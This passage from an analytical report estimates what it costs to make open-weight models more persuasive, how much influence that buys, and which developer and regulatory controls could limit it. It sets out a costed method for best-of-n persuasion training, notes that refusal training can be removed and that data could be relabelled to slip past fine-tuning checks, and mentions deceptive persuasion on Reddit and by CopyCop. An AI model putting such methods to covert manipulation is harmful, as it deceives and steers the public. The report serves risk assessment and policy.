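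The researchers had access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer funded by the UK government, so their claim about actors with limited resources is an inference from the model's size. It needs a cost estimate to support it.

### Estimating the bill

**Computing for training.** Hackenburg and colleagues started with the raw version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 100,000 ordinary conversations, each cut off at 2,106 tokens. At six operations per token for each parameter, this takes at most

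$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}106 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 6 \approx 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training reaches 40% of that speed, one chip finishes in about seven hours, which costs about £20 at an assumed rental price of £3 an hour. The actual cost was probably lower, because many of the conversations were shorter than the limit and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of all 8 billion.

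Meta had already paid to pre-train Llama-3.1-8B, which took about 75,000 times as many operations as the later training. At the same price and efficiency, that would cost more than £1.5 million. Anyone can download the resulting weights for free.

**Human data.** The average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes, and participants also answered questions before and after it. If each conversation takes 15 minutes of a participant's time and pay is £9 an hour, or £2.25 per conversation, then 56,283 conversations cost about £127,000. They would cost about £84,000 at £6 an hour and £169,000 at £12. Recruitment platforms also charge a fee.

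Training an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters as the reward model, in place of GPT-4o, would cost about £1,700. Hackenburg and colleagues turned each conversation into many training examples by stopping it after each turn and asking the model to predict four things, including the final persuasive effect and the participant's next reply. With about eight turns per conversation and about 1,050 tokens per example, the training data would total about 1.9 billion tokens. Training on it would take around 550 hours on one H100.

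**Running the model.** Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. When the reward model chose its replies, the small Llama sent an average of 5.9 messages per conversation. With 12 candidates per message, it wrote up to 71 drafts for the reward model to score. This estimate assumes that every draft and every scoring involves a full 2,106 tokens, and that the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed because writing one token at a time is inefficient. Each conversation then costs about 19p with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, compared with less than a fifth of a penny without selection. With 20 candidates, as in experiment 3, it would cost about 32p.

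| Item | Estimated cost | When it is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the 8B model to converse | £20 | Once |
| 56,283 conversations with people | £127,000 | Once |
| Training a 70B reward model | £1,700 | Once |
| Running with selection, 12 candidates | £190 per 1,000 conversations | Continually |
| Running without selection | Under £2 per 1,000 conversations | Continually |

Human data makes up about 99% of the one-off cost. Running costs would exceed the one-off cost only after about 650,000 conversations. If failed attempts meant that training took ten times as much computing, the total would rise by about £15,000, and payments to participants would still be by far the largest expense.

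The estimate leaves out wages. Two engineers working for three months at £8,000 a month each would add £48,000, more than the total cost of computing. The estimate also leaves out the cost of finding people who will talk to the finished model.

A developer might save money by collecting fewer conversations with people. A tenth as many would cost about £13,000, but the Science study's gain comes from the full set and may not hold with so much less data. Simulated listeners cost even less, but a model that gets better at persuading them may not get better at persuading people.

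Public records of behaviour are another substitute. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues, who searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs that the same author had posted at around the same time, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. They found 1.57 million pairs without paying any participants. A small model trained on explanations of the differences then outperformed GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive, by the study's measure. But people like a tweet for many reasons, including that they already agree with it, so this doesn't show that the model would be better at changing people's minds.

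Companies that run popular chatbots or advertising platforms already have records of how people respond to different wordings, so they could pay close to nothing for this data, which is otherwise the largest expense.

### What each route buys

A developer who starts with open weights can give the model better instructions, fine-tune it on existing persuasive text, or collect new human data and train a reward model. The next table lists the cost and measured gain of each route.

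| Route | Approximate one-off cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | Nothing | 2.05pp over the basic prompt in experiment 2 |
| SFT on existing arguments | Tens of pounds | 0.076 on the study's own attitude scale (*d* = 0.30) |
| Best-of-*n* selection with new human data | £130,000 | 3.04pp for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.32pp for the two Llama models together |

About seven in ten of the conversations used to measure the information prompt's gain were with the two Llama models, so the result is relevant to open models. The gain is only slightly smaller than those two models' gain from selection, and the prompt is a paragraph that Hackenburg and colleagues have published. Anyone with £130,000 to spend would therefore start with the prompt and ask what selection adds. The selection experiments covered all eight prompts, so selection's average gain doesn't depend on the model being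 badly instructed. The two gains may still overlap, since both come partly from replies with more factual claims.

The evidence that fine-tuning can be cheap comes from Dalmiere and colleagues, who trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on arguments that Anthropic had collected and paid people to rate. The new training therefore needed only computing, and they describe the approach as computationally accessible. Reading the trained model's texts moved participants' attitudes by 0.178, compared with 0.103 for texts from the same model before this stage of training.

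Dalmiere and colleagues' trained model also beat GPT-4, but GPT-4 had no detectable effect in their experiment, even with a persuasive prompt and information about the reader. Its texts moved people by 0.055, while the control group, who read only a single sentence stating the position, moved by 0.056. In the Science study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people about 6pp more than the control condition did, so something about the setup or the instructions may have made GPT-4 unusually weak in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment. Their result looks stronger than the Science study's because an 8-billion-parameter model achieved it without a reward model or any help from OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of how the small model would compare with a well-prompted commercial one.

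The experiment also used written texts instead of conversations, measured attitudes immediately afterwards, and was not preregistered. In the Science study, fine-tuning on 9,270 successful conversations didn't make the two Llama models significantly more persuasive. That version wasn't cheap either, because the conversations came from the same paid participants as the reward model's training data. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which result a new attempt would reproduce, but a developer could try it for tens of pounds. Testing whether it worked would cost far more than the training, because it requires human participants. Dalmiere and colleagues needed 835 to detect their effect.

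### Open models that nobody trained to persuade

The cheapest way to match GPT-4o in the Science study was to download a larger model. In experiment 1, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-chat had a persuasive effect of 8.68 percentage points, compared with 8.43 for GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues gave it no persuasion training and no reward model. They group it with the commercial models because Alibaba did its post-training, but its weights were free to download. Running it takes about nine times as much computing per token as running an 8-billion-parameter model, but under the assumptions above it still costs less than 2p per conversation.

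With Hackenburg and colleagues' own basic training instead of Alibaba's, the same model had an effect of only 6.26pp. The 2.4pp difference suggests that a company's ordinary post-training can add as much persuasion as best-of-*n* selection did for the Llama models. (Not every released model did this well. The larger Qwen1.5-110B-chat had an effect of 7.73pp.)

This also affects how we should read the small Llama's result, because that model started without its developer's post-training too. Someone building a persuasive model would more likely download the finished chat version, which costs the same and might well start above 5.93pp.

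Selection might also add less to an open-weight model that already has its developer's post-training. For commercial models, which all had such training, selection added an average of 0.63pp, about a quarter of its gain for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. If open-weight models with developer post-training behave the same way, £130,000 would buy well under 1pp. The Science study didn't test selection on such a model, so this is a guess, but it's a better guide to what a developer would gain today than the 3.04pp figure.

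Developers train finished chat models to refuse some requests, an obstacle that raw models largely lack. Anyone who has the weights can remove much of this behaviour with further training, and people have already published altered versions. Dalmiere and colleagues started with one of these. Refusals may hardly matter for ordinary political persuasion, since the commercial models in the Science study argued for hundreds of assigned positions on request.

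It's harder to say how persuasive an unmodified open-weight model is now. The newest ones in the Science study are from the Llama 3.1 family, which Meta released in July 2024. Among open models with identical post-training, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute was associated with a gain of 1.83pp (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), so larger models should be more persuasive. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that eight months of changes in a company's post-training can add about twice that. If the developers of open-weight models have made similar changes, the best of their models may now be more persuasive without any modification than the small Llama was with its reward model. Their post-training could also have made the models less persuasive unintentionally, since companies design it for other goals.

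The cost of persuasion training matters most if open-weight models are unpersuasive without it. If a free model is already as persuasive as a trained one, a developer's choice of model and prompt would matter more than the £130,000.

### An influence operation that runs its own model

At least one documented influence operation already runs its own open-weight models. CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake websites tracked by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about online threats. Recorded Future (2025) reports new evidence that the network generates text with self-hosted models based on Meta's Llama 3 instead of Western AI services. These models are "uncensored", meaning they have been altered to refuse fewer requests.

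Because CopyCop hosts its own model, no company can suspend its account or inspect its requests, as would have been possible with OpenAI's reward model. The network is a real operation already running an altered open model, so this part of Hackenburg and colleagues' concern is no longer hypothetical.

The published figures on CopyCop mostly measure its output. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* counts more than 300 websites since early 2025, posing as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checking organisations. The network published over 19,000 articles a month in an earlier phase, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

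Producing articles on this scale costs very little. If a model reads and writes a total of 2,000 tokens per article, then under the same assumptions as before, a 70-billion-parameter model could produce 19,000 articles in about 15 hours on one H100, for roughly £45. An 8-billion-parameter model would need less than two hours. The number of articles an operation publishes is therefore a poor guide to its budget, and it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

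CopyCop also differs from the persuasion experiments in that its models generate and rewrite articles for websites, whereas the Science study's largest effects came from conversations in which a model could answer objections. The excerpts of evidence that Recorded Future has published on the models cover who hosts them and what they refuse, neither of which makes a text more convincing. A network could run an uncensored model for years without collecting the human data required for persuasion training.

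Even if CopyCop's campaigns worked, some of their effect would also be hard to credit to a language model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes deepfakes, long dossiers meant to embarrass politicians, and fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Social media influencers and other Russian networks then spread the material. If one of these stories shifted opinion, the forged video or the influencer's following could explain the shift just as well as the article's wording could.

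## How much influence would such a model give its owner outside an experiment?

Training that adds two or three points per conversation would give a model's owner little influence over a population unless the owner already had an audience. The gain applies only to people who talk to the model. When researchers and one campaign tried to start such conversations with the public, fewer than 2% of the people they contacted took part. Much of the gain may also fade within weeks. The same training could give far more influence to a company whose assistant people already use every day.

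### From one conversation to a population

The average shift in a population's attitude is a product of five quantities:

$$\text{average shift} = r \times w \times e \times m \times k$$

Here *r* is the share of the population the owner reaches, *w* the share of those people willing to talk, *e* the effect per conversation, *m* the share of the effect left after a month, and *k* the share that remains after people hear opposing arguments. Persuasion training raises only *e*.

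The biggest limit on a persuasive model's influence outside an experiment is usually how few people are willing to talk with it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advert on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

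Suppose two campaigns want to raise support for high-speed rail among a million voters. Campaign A uses an ordinary chatbot. Campaign B has trained one that is 30% more persuasive, but has less money left for adverts. In both cases, 0.9% of the people who see the advert talk to the chatbot, 40% of the effect remains after a month, and nobody hears the other side.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
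| Voters who see the advert | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Conversations | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Immediate effect per conversation (pp) | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Effect left after a month (pp) | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Average shift across all voters (pp) | 0.017 | 0.006 |

Although Campaign B has the better model, it has a third of the influence. To catch up, it would need an effect of 24 percentage points per conversation, but the most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified reached 15.9.

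Reach and persuasiveness multiply, so reaching 23% fewer people cancels a 30% gain in persuasiveness. Audience sizes can easily differ a hundredfold, while selection with a reward model made the small Llama about 50% more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites work by Tappin that makes the same point about digital content in general.

Persuasiveness matters more once an owner has run out of new people to reach. Prolific, the platform that supplied participants for many of these experiments, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign that had recruited all of them could do better on Prolific only by persuading each person more.

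### What is left after a month

In the Science study, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in the other. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect on an index of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. But on a single question about college tuition, the increase in support fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, which is closer to the Science result.

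Results from other studies differ on how long the effects last. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a 20% reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of spoken conversations about party preference in which the effect was only 0.8% a week later. Party preference may be harder to shift for long than an opinion on a policy that people have rarely thought about.

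None of these follow-ups compared a persuasion-trained model with an untrained one, so we don't know how much of the gain from training lasts. The share that lasts could be smaller than it is for the model's whole persuasive effect. GPT-4o was more persuasive in conversation than a written message was, but that advantage shrank by 94% in a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 27% of AI's advantage over human persuaders remained after five to ten months.

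Selection with a reward model added 3.04 percentage points to the small Llama's immediate effect. If that gain fades at the same rate as GPT-4o's overall effect, about 1.2 points would remain after a month. If it fades as fast as the advantage of conversation over a written message, about 0.2 points would remain.

### What a persuaded person costs

Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of achieving both.

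In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. To estimate the cost of persuading one person, they divided the cost of each conversation by an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points.

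| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They put the cost of persuading someone with YouTube adverts at $100. (A "persuaded person" here is one extra supporter of a policy. Chen and colleagues call this a vote, but they didn't measure voting.)

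The comparison depends on an assumption that favours the chatbot. People pay less attention to an advert at home than in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would carry over. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. The next table applies each percentage to both methods.

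| Share of the survey effect that carries over | YouTube advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison takes the advert's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom one. The chatbot's effect should probably be discounted less, since people who answer a chatbot are paying attention. But Chen and colleagues noticed that the people they recruited on Prolific engaged more than those who came from Meta, so it is too generous to assume that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect. Even if it did, adverts would be cheaper once they kept more than about 2% of theirs.

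However, a better-instructed chatbot might have persuaded more people for the same money. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen actively and build rapport, an approach close to the deep canvassing prompt that came last in the Science study. It wrote a median of fewer than 300 words per conversation, about as many as the unconstrained AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* wrote in a single reply. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, seven newer models shifted attitudes more than campaign adverts did.

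A 30% more persuasive chatbot would cut the $74 figure to $57. Offering people a dollar to talk cut it slightly more, to $53.

These prices also allow a rough estimate of when training pays for itself. The estimate uses the £130,000 that a reward model and its data might cost, the extra computing for each conversation, an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound and Meta's price for a paid conversation. An owner who gained 30% from training would need about 310,000 conversations before training beat spending the same money on more adverts. At the response rate in the Meta trial, that means showing the advert to about 25 million people. With the 51% gain measured for the small Llama, the break-even point drops to about 150,000 conversations. The information prompt has no break-even point because it costs nothing.

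### The argument that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over

Three recent articles argue that experiments exaggerate how much influence AI has in practice. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and that people in experiments have already agreed to give it.

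Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet they lost heavily, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

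The election result is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots. Most of the money went on adverts, which can't respond to a voter's objections, and Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Polls are also wrong for other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will turn out.

The response rate is much better evidence, because it directly measures how many people will talk. It also shows why an election result could never settle the matter. If everyone who replied to the texts shifted by 9pp, the average attitude among all the voters contacted would move by only 0.15pp, which would be invisible beside a four-point polling error. Even a randomized trial would need roughly 600,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a shift, assuming that attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points. (Adjusting for people's starting attitudes would reduce that number.)

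The lack of a visible effect is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. That distinction matters to an owner deciding whether to pay for persuasion training. A shift of 0.15 percentage points could decide a very close race, but a model that was 30% more persuasive would raise the shift only to 0.20 points.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations. In 2024, OpenAI reported on five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many faked an audience by using ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. This shows that access to a fluent model doesn't produce an audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and an operation that persuaded people in private conversations would probably be harder to find than one that flooded social media.

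Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion", partly because people willing to take part may not hold their views strongly. People who choose to use a chatbot outside an experiment could also be harder to persuade because they may already agree with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people whose initial support was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose support was fairly high (the 75th). If a rail campaign's chatbot mostly attracts rail enthusiasts, extra persuasiveness gives the campaign less influence than the experiments suggest.

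Linch estimates that today's AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, and gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments. His definition of persuasion includes changing opinions in conversation, but also holding attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. The methods tested in the Science study weren't designed to improve the last three, so a model could be excellent at arguing for high-speed rail and still rate poorly on his scale.

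The best evidence that experiments can underestimate a model comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against those of the forum's users, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on the forum, their accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, and the people they persuaded were unpaid.

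The two percentiles measure different things, since people can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. The accounts also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, so some of their success may have come from the false identities. And the forum's audience had asked for an argument, unlike the audiences of political chatbots.

### Owners who already have an audience

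The strongest reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that some companies already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and some of those conversations are about politics. If an assistant has 100 million weekly users and 1% of them discuss a policy with it, that makes a million conversations a week. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would have to show its Meta advert to 130 million American adults to get 1.1 million conversations.

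Familiarity may also make a model more influential. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, found that some creators persuaded more per video because viewers trusted them, while others persuaded by posting a lot of political content. These analyses were exploratory and covered people, not chatbots, but an assistant that someone consults every day could have both advantages.

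Repeated conversations might also offset fading. If a conversation produces a 9pp shift and 40% of it survives each month, 3.6pp remains after one month. With a conversation every month, the shift remaining just before each new one would climb towards 6pp. This assumes every conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested.

Reward-model selection increased the persuasive effect of these companies' commercial models by only 0.63 percentage points on average. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that a company could perhaps gain more from its ordinary post-training.

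One contribution to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people may eventually be unable to avoid AI, because it will influence their friends and nearly everything they read. If so, refusing to talk to a chatbot would offer little protection. The argument is about future systems and isn't based on measurements.

Current assistants depend on people choosing to use them, and people usually want an answer rather than an argument. An assistant that kept steering its users towards high-speed rail could start to seem politically biased, and seeming biased made ChatGPT less persuasive in the experiment on economic misconceptions.

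## What can developers and governments do about persuasion-trained models?

Developers and governments can make it harder to train a persuasive model, but controls on training don't affect prompting, which is much cheaper than training a reward model and adds about as much persuasion. Rules on deployment can cover every method of making a model more persuasive, but a company can enforce its own rules only on models it hosts. Measures aimed at the audience are the main defence against someone who runs an altered open-weight model on their own computers.

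| Where someone could act | Methods it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Outsiders' fine-tuning and RL on new models | Prompts sent to hosted models, and weights already released |
| Fine-tuning services | SFT and reward models trained there | Prompts, and training on open weights |
| Data on who changed their mind | SFT, reward models and RL that learn from people | Prompts, and RL against simulated listeners |
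| Deployment | Every method, if a company hosts the model | Self-hosted models, unless a platform or regulator finds them |
| Audience | Every method | People who never see the warning or the reply |

### Before the weights are public

A company that keeps its models' weights private can control who fine-tunes them. It can't take the weights back after releasing them, so any test for dangerous persuasiveness has to happen before the release.

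OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for severe risks, treats a planned release of a model's weights as a reason for a new review. OpenAI's evaluators should then fine-tune the model themselves, because an attacker could do the same. This would be a good way to test for persuasion too, but OpenAI requires it only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

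OpenAI included persuasion in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but later removed it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the old "critical" level, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The most persuasive combinations in the Science study had an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, far below that level.

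OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it didn't meet the criteria. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Thezvi finds OpenAI's argument entirely unpersuasive. He reports that an evaluation of it by OpenAI's own o3 model included a recommendation to restore persuasion as at least a research category, OpenAI's label for risks that need more study before it tracks them fully. The evidence that persuasive effects fade supports OpenAI's argument, although an election result stands even if voters' opinions later return to what they were. Difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave persuasion out, since researchers can measure attitude change directly in people.

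The framework may change again, because OpenAI was rewriting it in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to two developments unrelated to persuasion: the Hugging Face breach and signs that its Astra model was nearing the critical level for cyberattacks.

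By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own rules in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell whether a shift of 9 percentage points would count.

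For a model that crosses the threshold, Google recommends security strong enough to keep its weights from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It doesn't recommend stronger security because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Google could still publish the weights if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

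### Rules on fine-tuning

A rule on fine-tuning services would have covered the Science study's reward model, which Hackenburg and colleagues trained through OpenAI. The company could look for training files that pair conversations with changes in attitude. But a customer could relabel persuasion scores as "satisfaction", and many uses of such data are harmless, such as improving a vaccination campaign. The rule also wouldn't cover anyone who trained the same reward model from open weights.

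OpenAI's framework generally doesn't require extra safety measures when the company fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below its thresholds, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that this drops an earlier requirement to test fine-tuned models.

Google checks new versions of a model after post-training by looking at characteristics such as size and general benchmark scores, all of which persuasion training could leave unchanged. Best-of-*n* selection doesn't retrain the writing model, so it wouldn't trigger the check. Google may also run small versions of its manipulation tests, and it tries to give models the kinds of tools that someone misusing them would build, which could include a reward model. But neither company's framework specifically requires a test after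 persuasion training.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties under EU law if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The next table compares this threshold with the estimates for copying the Science study's method from open weights.

| Training | Computing used (FLOP) | A third of the original model's | How far below |
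|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching Llama-3.1-8B to converse | 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 25,000 times |
| Training a 70B reward model | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 times |

To reach the threshold with the 8-billion-parameter model, a developer would have to spend about £500,000 on computing instead of £20. A threshold low enough to catch the £20 job would also catch a huge number of harmless fine-tunes, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what someone is training a model to do.

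### Should researchers publish persuasion data?

Collecting conversations with recorded changes in attitude is the most expensive part of building a persuasion reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues keep their data private, so other researchers can't check whether the reward model favours false claims or whether an open-weight model could replace it. Publishing the data would also help people build defences, and would reduce the advantage of companies that already have such data from their own users.

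The case against publishing the data is that it would remove about 99% of the estimated one-off cost, leaving roughly £1,700 for computing. A campaign that gained 30% from training would then need only about 4,000 conversations to recover its costs, compared with 310,000 if it had to collect the data itself. Publishing the finished reward model would remove the computing cost too. Nobody could reliably withdraw the data or the model once people had downloaded them.

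These savings matter less if selection adds as little to a modern model as it did to the commercial models in the Science study. Those models gained more from the information prompt, which Hackenburg and colleagues have already published. If modern models are similar, withholding the data protects against only a modest improvement on what anyone can do now.

The best compromise is probably to let vetted researchers analyse the conversations on a secure server and send test replies to the reward model without downloading it. They could then look for bias towards false claims. A campaign would still have to pay for its own data. The drawback is that independent researchers would need permission, and the people granting it might favour their colleagues.

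Governments can also restrict how companies collect and use such data. EU data-protection law already gives political opinions special protection, so companies generally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process them. Such rules could limit training on users' political conversations, but they wouldn't affect a model trained on conversations with simulated listeners.

### What a host can stop

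A company that hosts a model can see prompts that instruct the model to argue for a position and hide the intent to persuade. It can also see signs of best-of-*n* selection, such as 12 drafts of every reply. Neither proves misuse, because students ask for one-sided arguments and developers often generate several drafts.

OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release to deal with manipulation, and argues that this may work better than tests beforehand. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to do this if their models are powerful enough to pose such risks. OpenAI sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks on its list, but none for manipulation.

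That is reasonable for influence operations, because their success depends on an audience that laboratory tests can't measure. But a test before release could detect a change like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, where persuasion rose by 3.5 percentage points and the share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference in persuasion requires about 2,300 conversations, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points. At £2.25 each, they would cost about £5,000, a trivial amount for a company that releases frontier models.

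Google already tests models for manipulation in experiments on people. In the design described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model without explicit steering, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, they measure participants' attitudes again and their behaviour. These experiments can measure both how effectively a model manipulates people and how often it uses manipulative tactics. But they test the effect of steering a model, and training a model to persuade could have a larger effect.

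Developers also restrict what customers may do. OpenAI bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. It still bans influence operations. A group openly campaigning for high-speed rail might therefore be able to use Claude for work that OpenAI forbids.

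Developers can prohibit manipulation, but their models may not comply. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, rules out using them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, but concedes that its released models don't yet fully follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 followed the specification 79% of the time on average, but less often when it called for avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, found its red lines unchanged.

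The EU's AI Act can reach people who host their own models, because it applies to the use of a system as well as its sale. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet all of these conditions:

- They materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
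- They cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that argues for high-speed rail with accurate figures would almost certainly be legal. If it invented the figures, it would be deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the chatbot shifts the average listener's opinion of rail by a few points. The ban is much better suited to a chatbot that talks someone out of medical treatment than to one that slightly shifts the views of a million voters. Regulators can also enforce it only against people they can identify and reach, which seriously limits its use against a network like CopyCop.

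An instruction to stay accurate is one of two restrictions on a model's replies that have reduced persuasion in experiments. It cut the effect of GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. A host could add such an instruction to every conversation, though it would probably do much less against a campaign that has plenty of true facts to use.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested the other restriction, which held the AI to human speed and message length. This lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2pp, about a third. A social media platform could impose similar limits on automated accounts, even without control over the model behind them. Such limits would make general-purpose assistants much less useful, since people often want a long answer immediately. Neither experiment tested its restriction on a model with persuasion post-training.

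### Helping the audience

The simplest protection is to tell people they are dealing with AI, as the AI Act requires of most chatbots unless it's already obvious. People may have a right to know, but there's little evidence that knowing makes them harder to persuade. AI labels on policy messages made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were, and the models in the Science study persuaded people who knew they might be talking to an AI.

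Warnings about political bias look more effective, since ChatGPT persuaded people less when they saw it as biased. But ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions in that experiment, so distrust helped people keep mistaken beliefs. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of false claims without making them equally sceptical of true ones.

An opposing chatbot can counter a persuasive model by answering its claims. When Costello and colleagues followed the case for a conspiracy theory with a correction, belief ended up 3.2 to 5.8 points below its starting level. The correction worked regardless of how the persuader had become persuasive, so in principle it could also counter a self-hosted model.

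A second model that argues the other side would be harder to use against a political campaign, because voters would have to seek it out or accept an invitation. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advert accepted, even though it offered a dollar. An assistant that people already use could present the other side without recruiting anyone, but its owner would then decide which political arguments to answer.

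Correcting false claims also does nothing about a one-sided case built from true ones. For high-speed rail, the opposing chatbot would have to supply the missing facts about cost or disruption. Listeners might then return to their original views, or they might agree with whichever model spoke last. Researchers could test this by having the same people talk to both models in random order, with one of the models trained to persuade.
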